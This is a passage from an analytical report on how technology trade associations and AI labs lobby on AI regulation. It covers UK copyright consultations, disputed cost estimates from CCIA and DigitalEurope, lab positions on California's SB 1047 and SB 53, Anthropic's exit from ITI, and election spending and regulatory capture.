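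The creative industries opposed both exceptions. The British Copyright Council, which represents organisations of authors, performers and publishers, called the government's plan "ineffective, unworkable" and damaging. It also denied that the existing law was unclear, and asked for detailed, enforceable rules on what developers must disclose. According to *Permission to Learn*, a paper by the think tank Onward, the news media, book publishers and the music industry launched a campaign called "Make it Fair". Newspapers carried its slogan on their front pages on the last day of the consultation, publicity that a technology association would have had to pay for.

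### The fight over the Data (Use and Access) Act

Opponents also sought changes through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about data sharing and data protection. In early 2025 the House of Lords, in an effort led by the peer and film director Beeban Kidron, added amendments that would have made AI developers reveal which copyrighted works they had used. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the amendments, and the Lords sent new versions back several times.

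techUK (2025) wrote to the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, that the bill was "the wrong legislative vehicle" and that the government needed time to study the consultation responses. Ministers held the same position. When the bill became law in June 2025, it contained no duty to disclose. Instead, it required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development within nine months. techUK avoided the disclosure rule, and the creative industries got a deadline by which ministers had to explain themselves to Parliament.

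Kyle had meanwhile acknowledged the creative industries' resistance but still intended to change the law, according to Reed Smith's *UK tech secretary suggests compromise on AI copyright proposal*. The following March, a week before the government's report was due, techUK (2026) rejected a Lords committee's recommendations on the subject and again asked for more clarity on data mining.

In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, ministers said the opt-out was no longer their preferred option. They also said they would not reform copyright until they were confident that a change would help both the economy and creators.

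| Request | Who made it | Government's position, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad exception for data mining | techUK, OpenUK | Not adopted; more evidence to be gathered |
| No new exception | British Copyright Council | Granted for now |
| Enforceable rules on disclosing training material | British Copyright Council | Best practice first; a law remains possible |
| High-level disclosure, led by industry | Technology companies | Close to what the government proposed |
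| Keep AI and copyright out of the 2025 Act | techUK | Granted, apart from the duty to report |

### How much did rival industries change?

The consultation drew 11,520 responses, most of them from rights holders and the creative industries, and most opposed the government's preferred option. The total does not measure public opinion, because many people copied or adapted campaigners' template letters. A better reason to credit the creative industries is that two governments, a Conservative one in 2023 and a Labour one in 2026, gave up different data mining exceptions after strong opposition from them.

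The opt-out was also easy to abandon because few people wanted it. Creators thought it impractical, and some AI companies and researchers thought it stricter than the rules in other countries. techUK could have defended the government's compromise as its first choice, but its members had reason to hope for looser rules.

The economic case for changing the law was also weak. Officials could not establish how much investment a change would attract, and the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* called the effect of the existing rules on the economy "uncertain". Courts in the United States were still deciding similar questions. A cautious government might well have waited even without the campaign, though it would have had less reason to disown its proposal so plainly.

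The creative industries' victory is limited because little AI training happens in Britain. Onward noted that the best-known large language models were all trained abroad, and that London-based Stability AI said it did all its training abroad too. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The law protects British authors much better against a developer training models in Manchester than against one training them in California. For the same reason, keeping the law burdens techUK's small British members more than its multinational ones.

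Narayan said in autumn 2026 that an AI bill was unnecessary, partly because copyright law made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS whom Breese quotes, said that the minister was "overstating the position". Developers may train on material that they own or have licensed, and those that copy without permission are more likely to be sued by the owner than prosecuted. Copyright also does not address the safety of models that foreign companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

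### Who counts as a stakeholder?

British officials routinely write that they have consulted "stakeholders". Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues (2025), in *Who's at stake?*, examined 194 government documents on technology policy, mostly from 2017 to 2022, to find out whom they meant. The word appeared in 141 of them. In 81% of those, officials used it at least once without indicating who the stakeholders were, and they named particular types in fewer than half. Taylor and colleagues argue that this vagueness gives an impression of wide consultation while hiding who had influence.

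They also counted the sources that officials cited. Half (50.4%) were other British government documents. Industry supplied 15%, academics 13% and civil society 7%. Government documents made up 58% of the sources cited in the National AI Strategy and 79% of those in its action plan.

A citation is a rough sign of influence, since an official may cite a company's report only for the size of a market. The industry figure also combines companies with associations, so it does not show techUK's share. Still, officials cited industry twice as often as civil society, and readers usually could not tell whose advice the officials had followed.

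Neither the government nor any industry body seems to have replied publicly to the article. The 2026 copyright report is an improvement in some ways, because officials read each response individually and in most places distinguish the views of the creative industries from those of technology companies. But they also write that "many stakeholders" opposed legislation on licensing or wanted disclosure rules, without saying how many or which.

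### Who gets to talk to ministers?

The events of late 2026 reveal more about access to the prime minister than the published lists of ministers' meetings, which leave out what anyone asked for, because he described the conversations himself. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham spoke on 28 November to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. In a transcript published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham said that his proposals came partly from talks with the labs and partly from the AI Security Institute.

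In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, civil society groups complained that the government had not replied to the human rights committee by its deadline of 14 November. Business Quarter dates the reply to 20 November, so the groups may have written the letter before the reply came out. The reply was still late, and it emphasised the existing regulators that the committee had found inadequate.

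The contrast between a phone call and an open letter is striking, but a few calls in one week are a small sample. The prime minister also had an ordinary reason to call the labs, since they know things about their unreleased models that no campaign group could tell him. The labs were not asking him to leave them alone, and Burnham told MPs that some people in that world had said "intervention is needed". The calls show most clearly that a large AI company can reach Downing Street without techUK, though a firm of thirty people probably needs its help.

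## How do associations' studies and figures reach lawmakers?

Officials who never meet a trade association may still read its figures. Associations have economists and member surveys to produce numbers, which make a letter to a parliament more persuasive. But these numbers often lose their caveats as they pass from a report to a letter and then to the press. Two prominent estimates of what AI rules cost, one American and one European, are much weaker than the versions that reached readers suggest.

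### What associations publish

Cost estimates get the most attention. In July 2025, CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025) put the annual burden on American firms at between $38.9 billion and $97.6 billion. Complying with the rules accounted for only $2.2 billion of this. The Washington Examiner's *EU regulations impose heavy costs on US companies, study finds* opened with "nearly $100 billion per year" and mentioned the lower figure afterwards.

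Surveys are cheaper to produce. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reported that 65% of small businesses were concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. Concern is easy to express, and the figure doesn't show what the laws have cost anyone. DigitalEurope's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) describes a test the association ran in which companies tried out the draft law before the EU adopted it.

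Bill trackers save legislators' staff a lot of reading, but they also contain arguments about policy. In the survey of state AI bills that Jones announced on 1 December 2026, CCIA covers chatbots, watermarks and digital replicas of people, and warns against broad definitions and expansive liability. Associations also draft model clauses, which are harder to trace than statistics because lawmakers can copy them without naming the source.

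Associations usually publish a study with a press release, and lobbyists then quote it in letters and at hearings. BSA, for instance, took its 2021 proposals on bias to a House task force within months. Companies can also cite associations as if they were independent. In a submission on EU digital law in the German parliament's lobbying register, Meta lists BusinessEurope, the employers' body, alongside the OECD among its "authoritative third-party sources".

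### Six hundred billion dollars from preemption

On 28 November 2025, while House leaders were trying to add preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill, CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, reached that figure by adding two calculations.

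The smaller figure concerns federal purchasing. The federal government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services contractors, such as consultants and accountants, or roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade. CCIA's research had found that workers who used AI tools were 15% more productive on average. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, and multiplied the two percentages to get a productivity gain of 3%. He also assumed competition would force contractors to pass on the whole gain in lower prices, saving the government 3% of the $1.3 trillion, or $39 billion.

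The multiplication works only if preemption raises the share of these workers who use AI by 20 percentage points. A survey that CCIA commissioned found that nearly 40% of workers already used AI frequently at work. If contractors' staff used it at the same rate, a 20% rise in use would add about eight percentage points, and the saving would be about $16 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener started from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He spread the rise evenly over ten years, so that GDP would be 0.15% above the official forecast in 2026, 0.3% above it in 2027, and so on. The extra output grows from $47 billion in the first year to $659 billion in the last, and totals about $3.2 trillion. Federal receipts average 17.3% of GDP, so the extra output would bring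 in about $561 billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not the effect of preempting state laws. By crediting preemption with the full 1.5%, Wagener in effect assumed that AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years if states kept their laws. He is more cautious in his text, where he predicts that state laws would slow adoption and push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten years.

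| Assumption | Value in the estimate | Total if halved |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI's GDP gain that depends on preemption | 100% | About $320 billion |
| AI's effect on GDP by 2035 | 1.5% | About $320 billion |
| Extra adoption among contractors | 20% | About $580 billion |
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 15% | About $580 billion |

Half is still a generous share. In the purchasing calculation, Wagener assumed that preemption would raise adoption by a fifth. If it also raised AI's contribution to GDP by a fifth, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion. If state laws instead delayed the whole gain by a year, which is closer to the mechanism he describes, preempting them would bring in about $97 billion.

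CCIA called the estimate conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast of $660 billion a year was the lowest of the four it considered. The others ranged from $2.9 trillion to $5.3 trillion. AI may well matter more to the economy than Penn Wharton expected, but that would not show how much of the growth state laws would prevent. The estimate also leaves out any cost of removing those laws, such as losses from fraud or discrimination that they would have prevented.

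Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion. It assumed a larger productivity gain for AI users, 25%, which raised the saving on purchases to $65 billion. But it estimated only $204 billion in tax revenue because it counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year, although higher growth accumulates. The November method is better on that point. Still, an estimate that more than doubles in six months because its author changed the method is a poor basis for a federal budget, and CCIA wanted both versions to count in official estimates of a bill's cost.

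The press quickly repeated the figure. CFO Dive reported the "fiscal windfall" and noted that CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon and Meta. S&P Global attributed the figure to CCIA and named the two sources of savings, but the passage did not explain that the larger saving depended on attributing all of AI's growth to preemption. The defence bill amendment failed, but the figure was still in circulation a year later, when Broadband Breakfast noted that it rested on CCIA's own assumptions and asked whether it could persuade a Democratic House.

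### €600,000 for a firm of 50

DigitalEurope has published cost figures for manufacturers whose products contain AI. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) wrote on 13 March that a company with 50 workers could face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 if its AI tool counted as high-risk, and would then pay up to €150,000 a year. She argued for moving such products out of the AI Act's main requirements and for delaying the Act.

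The lower figure comes from the Commission's side. In a joint industry statement on Thursday, DigitalEurope had told Parliament and the Council that, by the Commission's analysis, a small or medium-sized firm could face initial costs of "up to €319,000". On Friday, that maximum was presented as a minimum.

The analysis is a study that the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote for the Commission before it proposed the Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how long each task would take, multiplied that by standard labour costs, then checked the results with industry and compared them with other product rules. Neither their summary nor their conclusion contains the figure of €319,000. The nearest is €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system,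 the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products.

The €600,000 comes from *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI. The Act's technical standards were unfinished, so the companies reported costs they expected, not costs they had paid. Bonefeld-Dahl's references give the total as the sum of €300,000 in annual operating costs, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff.

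The €600,000 total combines sums from different companies. Some providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, which the study called a significant burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. A medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000. Legal technology companies reported costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year, and the total uses the top of that range. Two of the three sums are annual, so they do not belong in an initial cost, and the legal companies' figure may already include staff. Bonefeld-Dahl then added as much as €150,000 a year. The study's section on compliance costs does not give the €600,000 total.

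The study is also not neutral. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems, while Jäck works for an institute linked to the venture capital firm General Catalyst. One trade association was therefore relying on research by a board member of another. However, Kilian's interests are mixed, because a testing company can profit from strict rules.

| Cost | Renda and colleagues, 2021 | DigitalEurope, 2026 |
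|---|---|---|
| Starting costs | €193,000–330,000 for a new quality system | €320,000–600,000 |
| Outside certification | €16,800–23,000 per product, by one of two procedures | Over €200,000, from one company, inside the higher total |
| Each later year | €71,400 for the quality system and €29,277 per product | Up to €150,000 |

Based on the 2021 figures, a firm with one high-risk product would pay about €101,000 a year, and a firm with two or three would pay close to DigitalEurope's figure of €150,000. Renda and colleagues expected companies to do some of this work without a law, which would lower the cost of each product by about 36% by 2025.

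The starting cost depends mainly on whether a company already has a quality system. Medical device makers must have one under existing EU law and can build the AI requirements into it, so companies already covered by strict product rules were an awkward example for DigitalEurope to choose. One expert quoted in the study put the cost of a new system at €80,000 to €160,000 for an organisation with 100 staff, twice the size of the firm in Bonefeld-Dahl's example.

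The 2021 study's estimates are probably too low for some firms. They exclude the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, on whom small companies rely most. The study describes its estimates as tentative and warns that a shortage of qualified inspection bodies could make early certification much more expensive. A small company starting from nothing could plausibly spend €320,000. DigitalEurope has offered no real evidence that €600,000 is a typical starting cost, and its footnote does not explain the joint statement's claim that such costs would take 30–40% of small firms' profits.

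A second DigitalEurope figure differed more from its source. In September 2025, DigitalEurope's *The Executive Brief* (2025) put the annual cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion. It credited the 2021 study in a footnote and noted the assumption that the rules would cover 10% of AI products. But the study's estimate for 2025 was €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion for the AI industry worldwide. In its estimates for 2022, the EU accounted for about 22% of the global cost. The same share of the 2025 range would be roughly €350 million to €730 million.

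By March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl was presenting the €3.3 billion as DigitalEurope's own estimate, although her reference led back to the brief. She also left out the 10% assumption. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* then repeated the figure, along with the costs for a firm of 50, and named only DigitalEurope as the source. Policymakers were thus given a number from a study for the Commission as industry evidence about the Commission's law.

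### What associations cite when they write to US agencies

American agencies ask for written comments before they issue a rule, and often when they are only gathering ideas. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence in these comments. It covers 40 AI dockets (public files on proposed rules or requests for information) at ten federal agencies. Each docket had led to some government response. The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped comments under two pages (most of them from individuals), mass-campaign letters and files without usable text, which left 2,664.

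The researchers used a language model to extract the citations and tested it against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Their statistical model compared types of commenter and adjusted for comment length, because longer comments cite more. It also adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly.

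Companies cited about four sources in a comment of typical length. Trade associations and coalitions cited 1.67 times as many. The table shows how often each group cited each kind of source relative to companies, which are set at 1. An asterisk marks a difference from companies that is not statistically significant.

| Source | Trade and coalition bodies | Civil society | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
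| All citations | 1.67 | 2.32 | 2.40 |
| Legal sources | 3.33 | 2.20 | 1.19* |
| Government documents | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.59* |
| Websites | 1.73 | 2.55 | 1.52* |
| Research articles | 1.13* | 3.39 | 8.16 |

Associations stood out most for citing legal sources, but their ratio of 3.33 is relative to a low base, since companies cited legal sources 94% less often than websites. Associations cited no more research articles than companies did, while civil society groups cited more than three times as many as companies and universities about eight times as many.

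Tran and colleagues read this as a sign of a division of labour, in which companies write from experience and cite informal sources while their associations argue in the legal and regulatory terms that agencies use. That fits how associations work, since a company can leave legal research to a body it already pays. But the researchers compared averages and did not match associations with their own members, so they could not see whether any company relied on its association for legal arguments. Associations may cite more law because lawyers write their comments. The category also covers coalitions and bodies from any industry, such as publishers' associations, which would have good reason to cite copyright law.

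The researchers also asked whether industry overwhelms regulators with technical information, which they call information capture. They found little support for this in the comments alone, because companies cited less than every other group except individuals. But they point out that, outside the comments, industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

The study does not measure any effect on regulators, which is its biggest limit. Many of the dockets have not produced a rule, so there was often no outcome to compare with the comments. The researchers also did not examine how commenters used their sources, and a long list of citations can be as selective as a short one.

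The method also misses much of the material that associations produce. Only 7 of the 443 research works that trade and coalition bodies cited were their own, or 1.6%, compared with 15.6% for companies. Associations seldom publish in journals, so the low share doesn't show that they rarely cite their own work. The researchers would normally have classed a cost estimate on an association's website as a website, a category for which they had less complete information about authorship. If the association had attached the estimate to its comment as a separate file, they would have left it out.

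## When do associations and individual AI labs part ways?

In September 2026 Anthropic resigned from ITI because the association was lobbying against three bills on chip exports that Anthropic supported. AI labs seldom break with an association so publicly. More often an association opposes a bill while one of its members speaks more favorably of the bill. Outsiders then have to guess whether the member disagrees with the association or is content to let it oppose the bill on the member's behalf.

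### Which lab belongs to what

Google and Meta publish lists of the groups they support, and Microsoft has published its American association dues up to its 2024 financial year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's memberships are easier to trace through the associations. BSA (2024) announced OpenAI as a member that July, and TechNet has admitted both companies. The table combines these records with reporting by Axios on ITI and by Tanglis and O'Grady on data centres.

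| Body | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Yes | Until September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TechNet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| BSA | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| CCIA | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| NetChoice | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Chamber of Progress | – | – | Yes, without a vote | – | – |
| US Chamber of Commerce | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data Center Coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
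| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A dash means only that these records show no membership. Microsoft's own list omits BSA, for instance, although MLex names Microsoft as a BSA member.

Microsoft reports that $81,375 of its ITI dues were not tax-deductible. If that was 17.5% of its dues, the same share as Accenture's, Microsoft paid ITI $465,000, nearly twice as much as Accenture. This is within the range Microsoft reports for ITI, $100,000 to $499,000.

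A company's payments to a group are weak evidence that it agrees with the group. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists both ITI, which opposed the chip bills, and American Compass, a conservative think tank that backed them. Meta says it does "not always agree with every policy or position" of the groups on its own list.

Seats on governing bodies probably matter more. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists employees of Google, Amazon and Apple, and senior executives of Google and Amazon sat on TechNet's executive council in 2025. Google and Amazon are investors in Anthropic, so two of its investors help run associations that have opposed laws Anthropic supported.

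### What the Frontier Model Forum does

When Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum, Fortune (2023) called it a trade organisation that would help craft new regulations. It has since done little of what a trade association normally does. Its members share methods for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and have put money into a fund for outside safety research. In 2025 they agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

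TechNet and the Frontier Model Forum also admit members differently. TechNet takes companies of almost any kind, and Axios (2024) explained that growing companies join it for support and to fight bills they oppose. According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum requires evidence that a company can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The company must publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks, and have a safety review that could delay or suspend a release. It must also support third-party evaluations and commit money for at least three years. The six members listed are Amazon and the five companies in the table.

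A law requiring developers to publish a safety plan would therefore hold Forum members to something they had already promised, and it would also bind competitors that had made no such promise. That gives the labs a commercial reason to accept such a law, and most TechNet members do not have that reason.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test of whether trade associations and AI labs would take the same position. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

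That July, Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill only if they changed it substantially. It mainly asked them to restrict the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred and to drop a proposed new state agency for frontier models. Legislators largely met both requests in August. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this.

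On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, arguing that rules for frontier models should be federal. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. His point was fair, although a company that thinks states should not legislate at all has no need to address individual provisions. Google and Meta had also sent Wiener letters of concern, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*. Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development.

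TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress all opposed California's SB 1047. They mainly argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, as CCIA had told the White House in 2016. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Governor Newsom for a veto, citing criticism of the bill by Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two California Democrats in Congress to whom he was more likely to listen than to a business lobby.

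Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, which was close to the associations' argument. But OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors and members of his own party had also urged caution, so the similarity does not show who influenced him.

Anthropic was the exception on SB 1047. The other three companies sided with the associations, and they did so in their own names.

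### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

| Issue | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 as signed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for the strictest duties | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $500 million in annual revenue, as well as a frontier model |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
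| Safety plan | Write it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the duty that members of the Frontier Model Forum had already accepted and dropped most of what they had disliked in SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. After the bill became law, OpenAI and Meta both spoke well of it.

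The associations changed their positions much less. Chamber of Progress criticised SB 53 as it had SB 1047. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill covered only large developers, when smaller ones might build equally dangerous models. This is a strange complaint from TechNet, since many of its small members gained from the exemption. It makes more sense as an argument against the whole bill, and it repeated a point from Newsom's veto message the year before.

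### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic agrees with the associations that a federal law should displace at least some state laws. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Anthropic's draft is the clearest sign of what the company would have changed in the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The act leaves that decision to the commerce secretary. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

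Anthropic, like NetChoice in June, was thus asking for lighter federal supervision than the sponsors had proposed. Unlike NetChoice, it offered to accept compulsory duties, which it set out in its own text. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, came fairly close to that position when it called the June draft a "strong basis" for talks, according to MLex's *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says*.

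Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA was not among the nine organisations quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act. This is weak evidence that CCIA opposed the Act, because a sponsor's press office chooses which quotations to publish, and CCIA could have been neutral or still consulting its members. Schruers' later comments on audits are better evidence of its view.

### Disagreement, or a division of labour?

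A lab and its association may take different positions because they want different things. They may also have divided the work, so that the association opposes a bill that the lab publicly welcomes. The lab then protects its reputation while its dues pay for the opposition it wants. Toenshoff's findings on climate lobbying make this second explanation plausible.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at what a lab does when supporting a bill requires a sacrifice. A lab that really supports the bill can publish the specific changes it wants, spend money to help pass it or leave the association. A lab that has divided the work with its association will probably praise the bill only after the outcome is settled, and keep paying its dues. Late praise alone proves little, however, because a lab that lost the argument over a bill may just want to be polite to the governor.

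Private documents would be better evidence. Drafts of an association's letter, with members' comments, would show whether the lab had objected, but associations do not release them. Officials' emails and meeting notes can show whether a company asked for the same thing in private as in public. On the EU AI Act, such records showed Google and Microsoft privately making the same case as BSA.

On this evidence, Anthropic's disagreement with ITI was real. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that ITI had written to the House and Senate Armed Services committees asking them to remove three bills from the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review licences to export advanced chips to hostile countries. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips to stop smuggling. The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment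 to China. ITI argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in global markets, and called an 18-month review period "an eternity".

ITI confirmed that Anthropic was leaving because of "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership". An objecting member can usually get a sentence removed from an association's paper, but here the association kept its position and Anthropic left. ITI's other members include Nvidia, which sells the chips that Chinese labs want to buy. Nvidia had at least as much reason to feel strongly as Anthropic, which competes with those labs. Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated concern about China's military support the same position, so its resignation doesn't establish which mattered more.

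General hostility can't explain the resignation either. Six months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. CCIA (2026) joined BSA, SIIA and TechNet in a letter to the White House warning of "unintended consequences". According to TechNet, ITI then joined CCIA, SIIA and TechNet in a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. All their members sell, or might sell, to the government, so the associations could easily agree to defend Anthropic even though many members disliked its views on regulation.

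OpenAI and Meta are harder to classify. Both belong to TechNet, which opposed SB 53, and both spoke favourably of the bill after it was signed. They may have left the opposition to TechNet. But both had objected to SB 1047 under their own names, which did some harm to their reputations, so neither seems to need an association to object on its behalf. They may also have minded SB 53 less because it was a much milder bill. Public records are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

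Chamber of Progress is a poor test of either pattern because its funders can't veto its positions. A difference between it and Google would therefore reveal little about what Google wants.

### Election money

Associations have played a small part in election spending, the largest new channel of AI influence. A super PAC needs only a few donors who agree, while an association would have to persuade its members to back the same candidates, and some members forbid the use of their money for this purpose. Microsoft's *Public policy engagement* page rules out contributions to Section 527 groups, the tax category for organisations formed to influence elections, and bars associations it belongs to from using its money for independent election spending. The US Chamber of Commerce, which has long spent money on campaigns, is an exception among the bodies in the table.

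Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz backs, started with commitments of more than $100 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also contributed as an individual. Like the associations, the group wants a single national framework for AI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. While the governor was considering the act, CCIA could only warn of a patchwork of state rules, but a super PAC can spend money to defeat a law's sponsor. Andreessen Horowitz also lobbies on AI, and Tanglis and O'Grady counted 42 lobbyists who worked for it on AI issues in 2025, three fewer than ITI had.

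Meta set up its own groups to support candidates for state office. It lists four Section 527 organisations: Forge the Future Project, Making Our Tomorrow, American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. State elections are useful to Meta because states pass most American AI laws.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, is one of the group's leaders. Anthropic and another AI lab, or at least that lab's president, were thus financing rival campaigns while both companies belonged to ITI.

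By the spring of 2026, technology companies and their leaders had put more than $190 million into their super PACs, according to Issue One's *New report details how Big Tech injects huge sums* (2026). That is more than nine times what the 11 companies on Issue One's list and their associations spent on federal lobbying in the first quarter. TechNet would need over a century to spend as much at its first-quarter rate. The total is not the final figure for the elections, and it covers the industry's fights over children's safety and other issues as well as AI.

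The spending seems to have achieved little in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. It also found little sign that AI decided votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. If AI moved few votes, the pro-safety groups' good results probably owe a lot to the Democrats' large gains, and a group that had backed more Democrats would have looked successful whatever it spent. Wins and losses are also a poor measure of influence, because campaign groups often support candidates who are likely to win anyway.

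Spending can also influence politicians it does not target. A legislator who saw these groups spend against a colleague for sponsoring an AI bill may decide not to sponsor one, and that effect would not show up in election results. Researchers will be able to look for it in the 2027 sessions by comparing how many AI bills legislators introduce in states where the groups spent heavily and in similar states where they did not.

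## Do governments follow associations more than civil society?

A law can match what a trade association asked for because the association persuaded officials, or because the officials already wanted the same thing. Political scientists use "preference attainment" to mean how closely a final rule matches a group's request, whatever caused the match. It is fairly easy to measure, and most of the evidence on AI lobbying measures it. A group has influence only if the rule would have been different without the group's lobbying, which is much harder to show.

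A bill's final text does not show by itself how much the associations influenced it. Suppose a bill raises ten disputed points, and the final text matches the associations' position on six and civil society groups' position on four. If the sponsor's first draft, which she wrote before hearing from anyone, matched the associations' position on seven, the text moved towards civil society. The associations may still have had some influence, because without their lobbying she might have given way on three points instead of one. Researchers have to estimate what she would have written without the lobbying, because nobody can observe it.

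The score also depends on what each group asks for. A group will look unsuccessful if it asks for twice what it expects, and powerful if it endorses what lawmakers have already settled, as CCIA did with the fixed dates in the EU's 2026 delay.

### When is a match evidence of capture?

Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than influence. Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define it as regulation that consistently or repeatedly serves the regulated industry instead of the public interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself", according to The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016). Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show that the public lost out, that this happened repeatedly, and that the industry caused it. Showing that one rule matches one industry request does not establish any of these.

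Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, call the evidence standards in earlier capture research "rather low". Many researchers had shown that decisions tended to follow an industry's wishes, but few had ruled out other explanations. Officials may be representing voters who want what the industry wants. They may have sound reasons to give weight to certain features of an industry, such as its number of small firms. Or the industry and the public may want the same thing. Connecticut's narrower definition of an "AI companion", for example, suited CCIA's members, and consumers had little to gain from a broader one that covered ordinary customer service bots.

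The public interest is also hard to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggested defining it by the purposes of the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture would mean industry pulling an agency away from what the law intended. He sees capture as a matter of degree, from weak cases to strong ones in which the industry in effect writes the policy. His benchmark works for an agency that enforces an established law, but it is little help with AI in the United States, where the associations are still fighting over what the first general statute should contain.

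Agreement between officials and industry may result from earlier influence. A chapter published by the Tobin Project, an American research organisation, describes "cultural capture", in which an industry influences regulators indirectly, without needing a deal. An official who has spent years hearing that existing law covers AI may sincerely believe it by the time a bill appears. If researchers compared her views just before and after the lobbying on that bill, they would find no change and conclude that she had reached her view independently.

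### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

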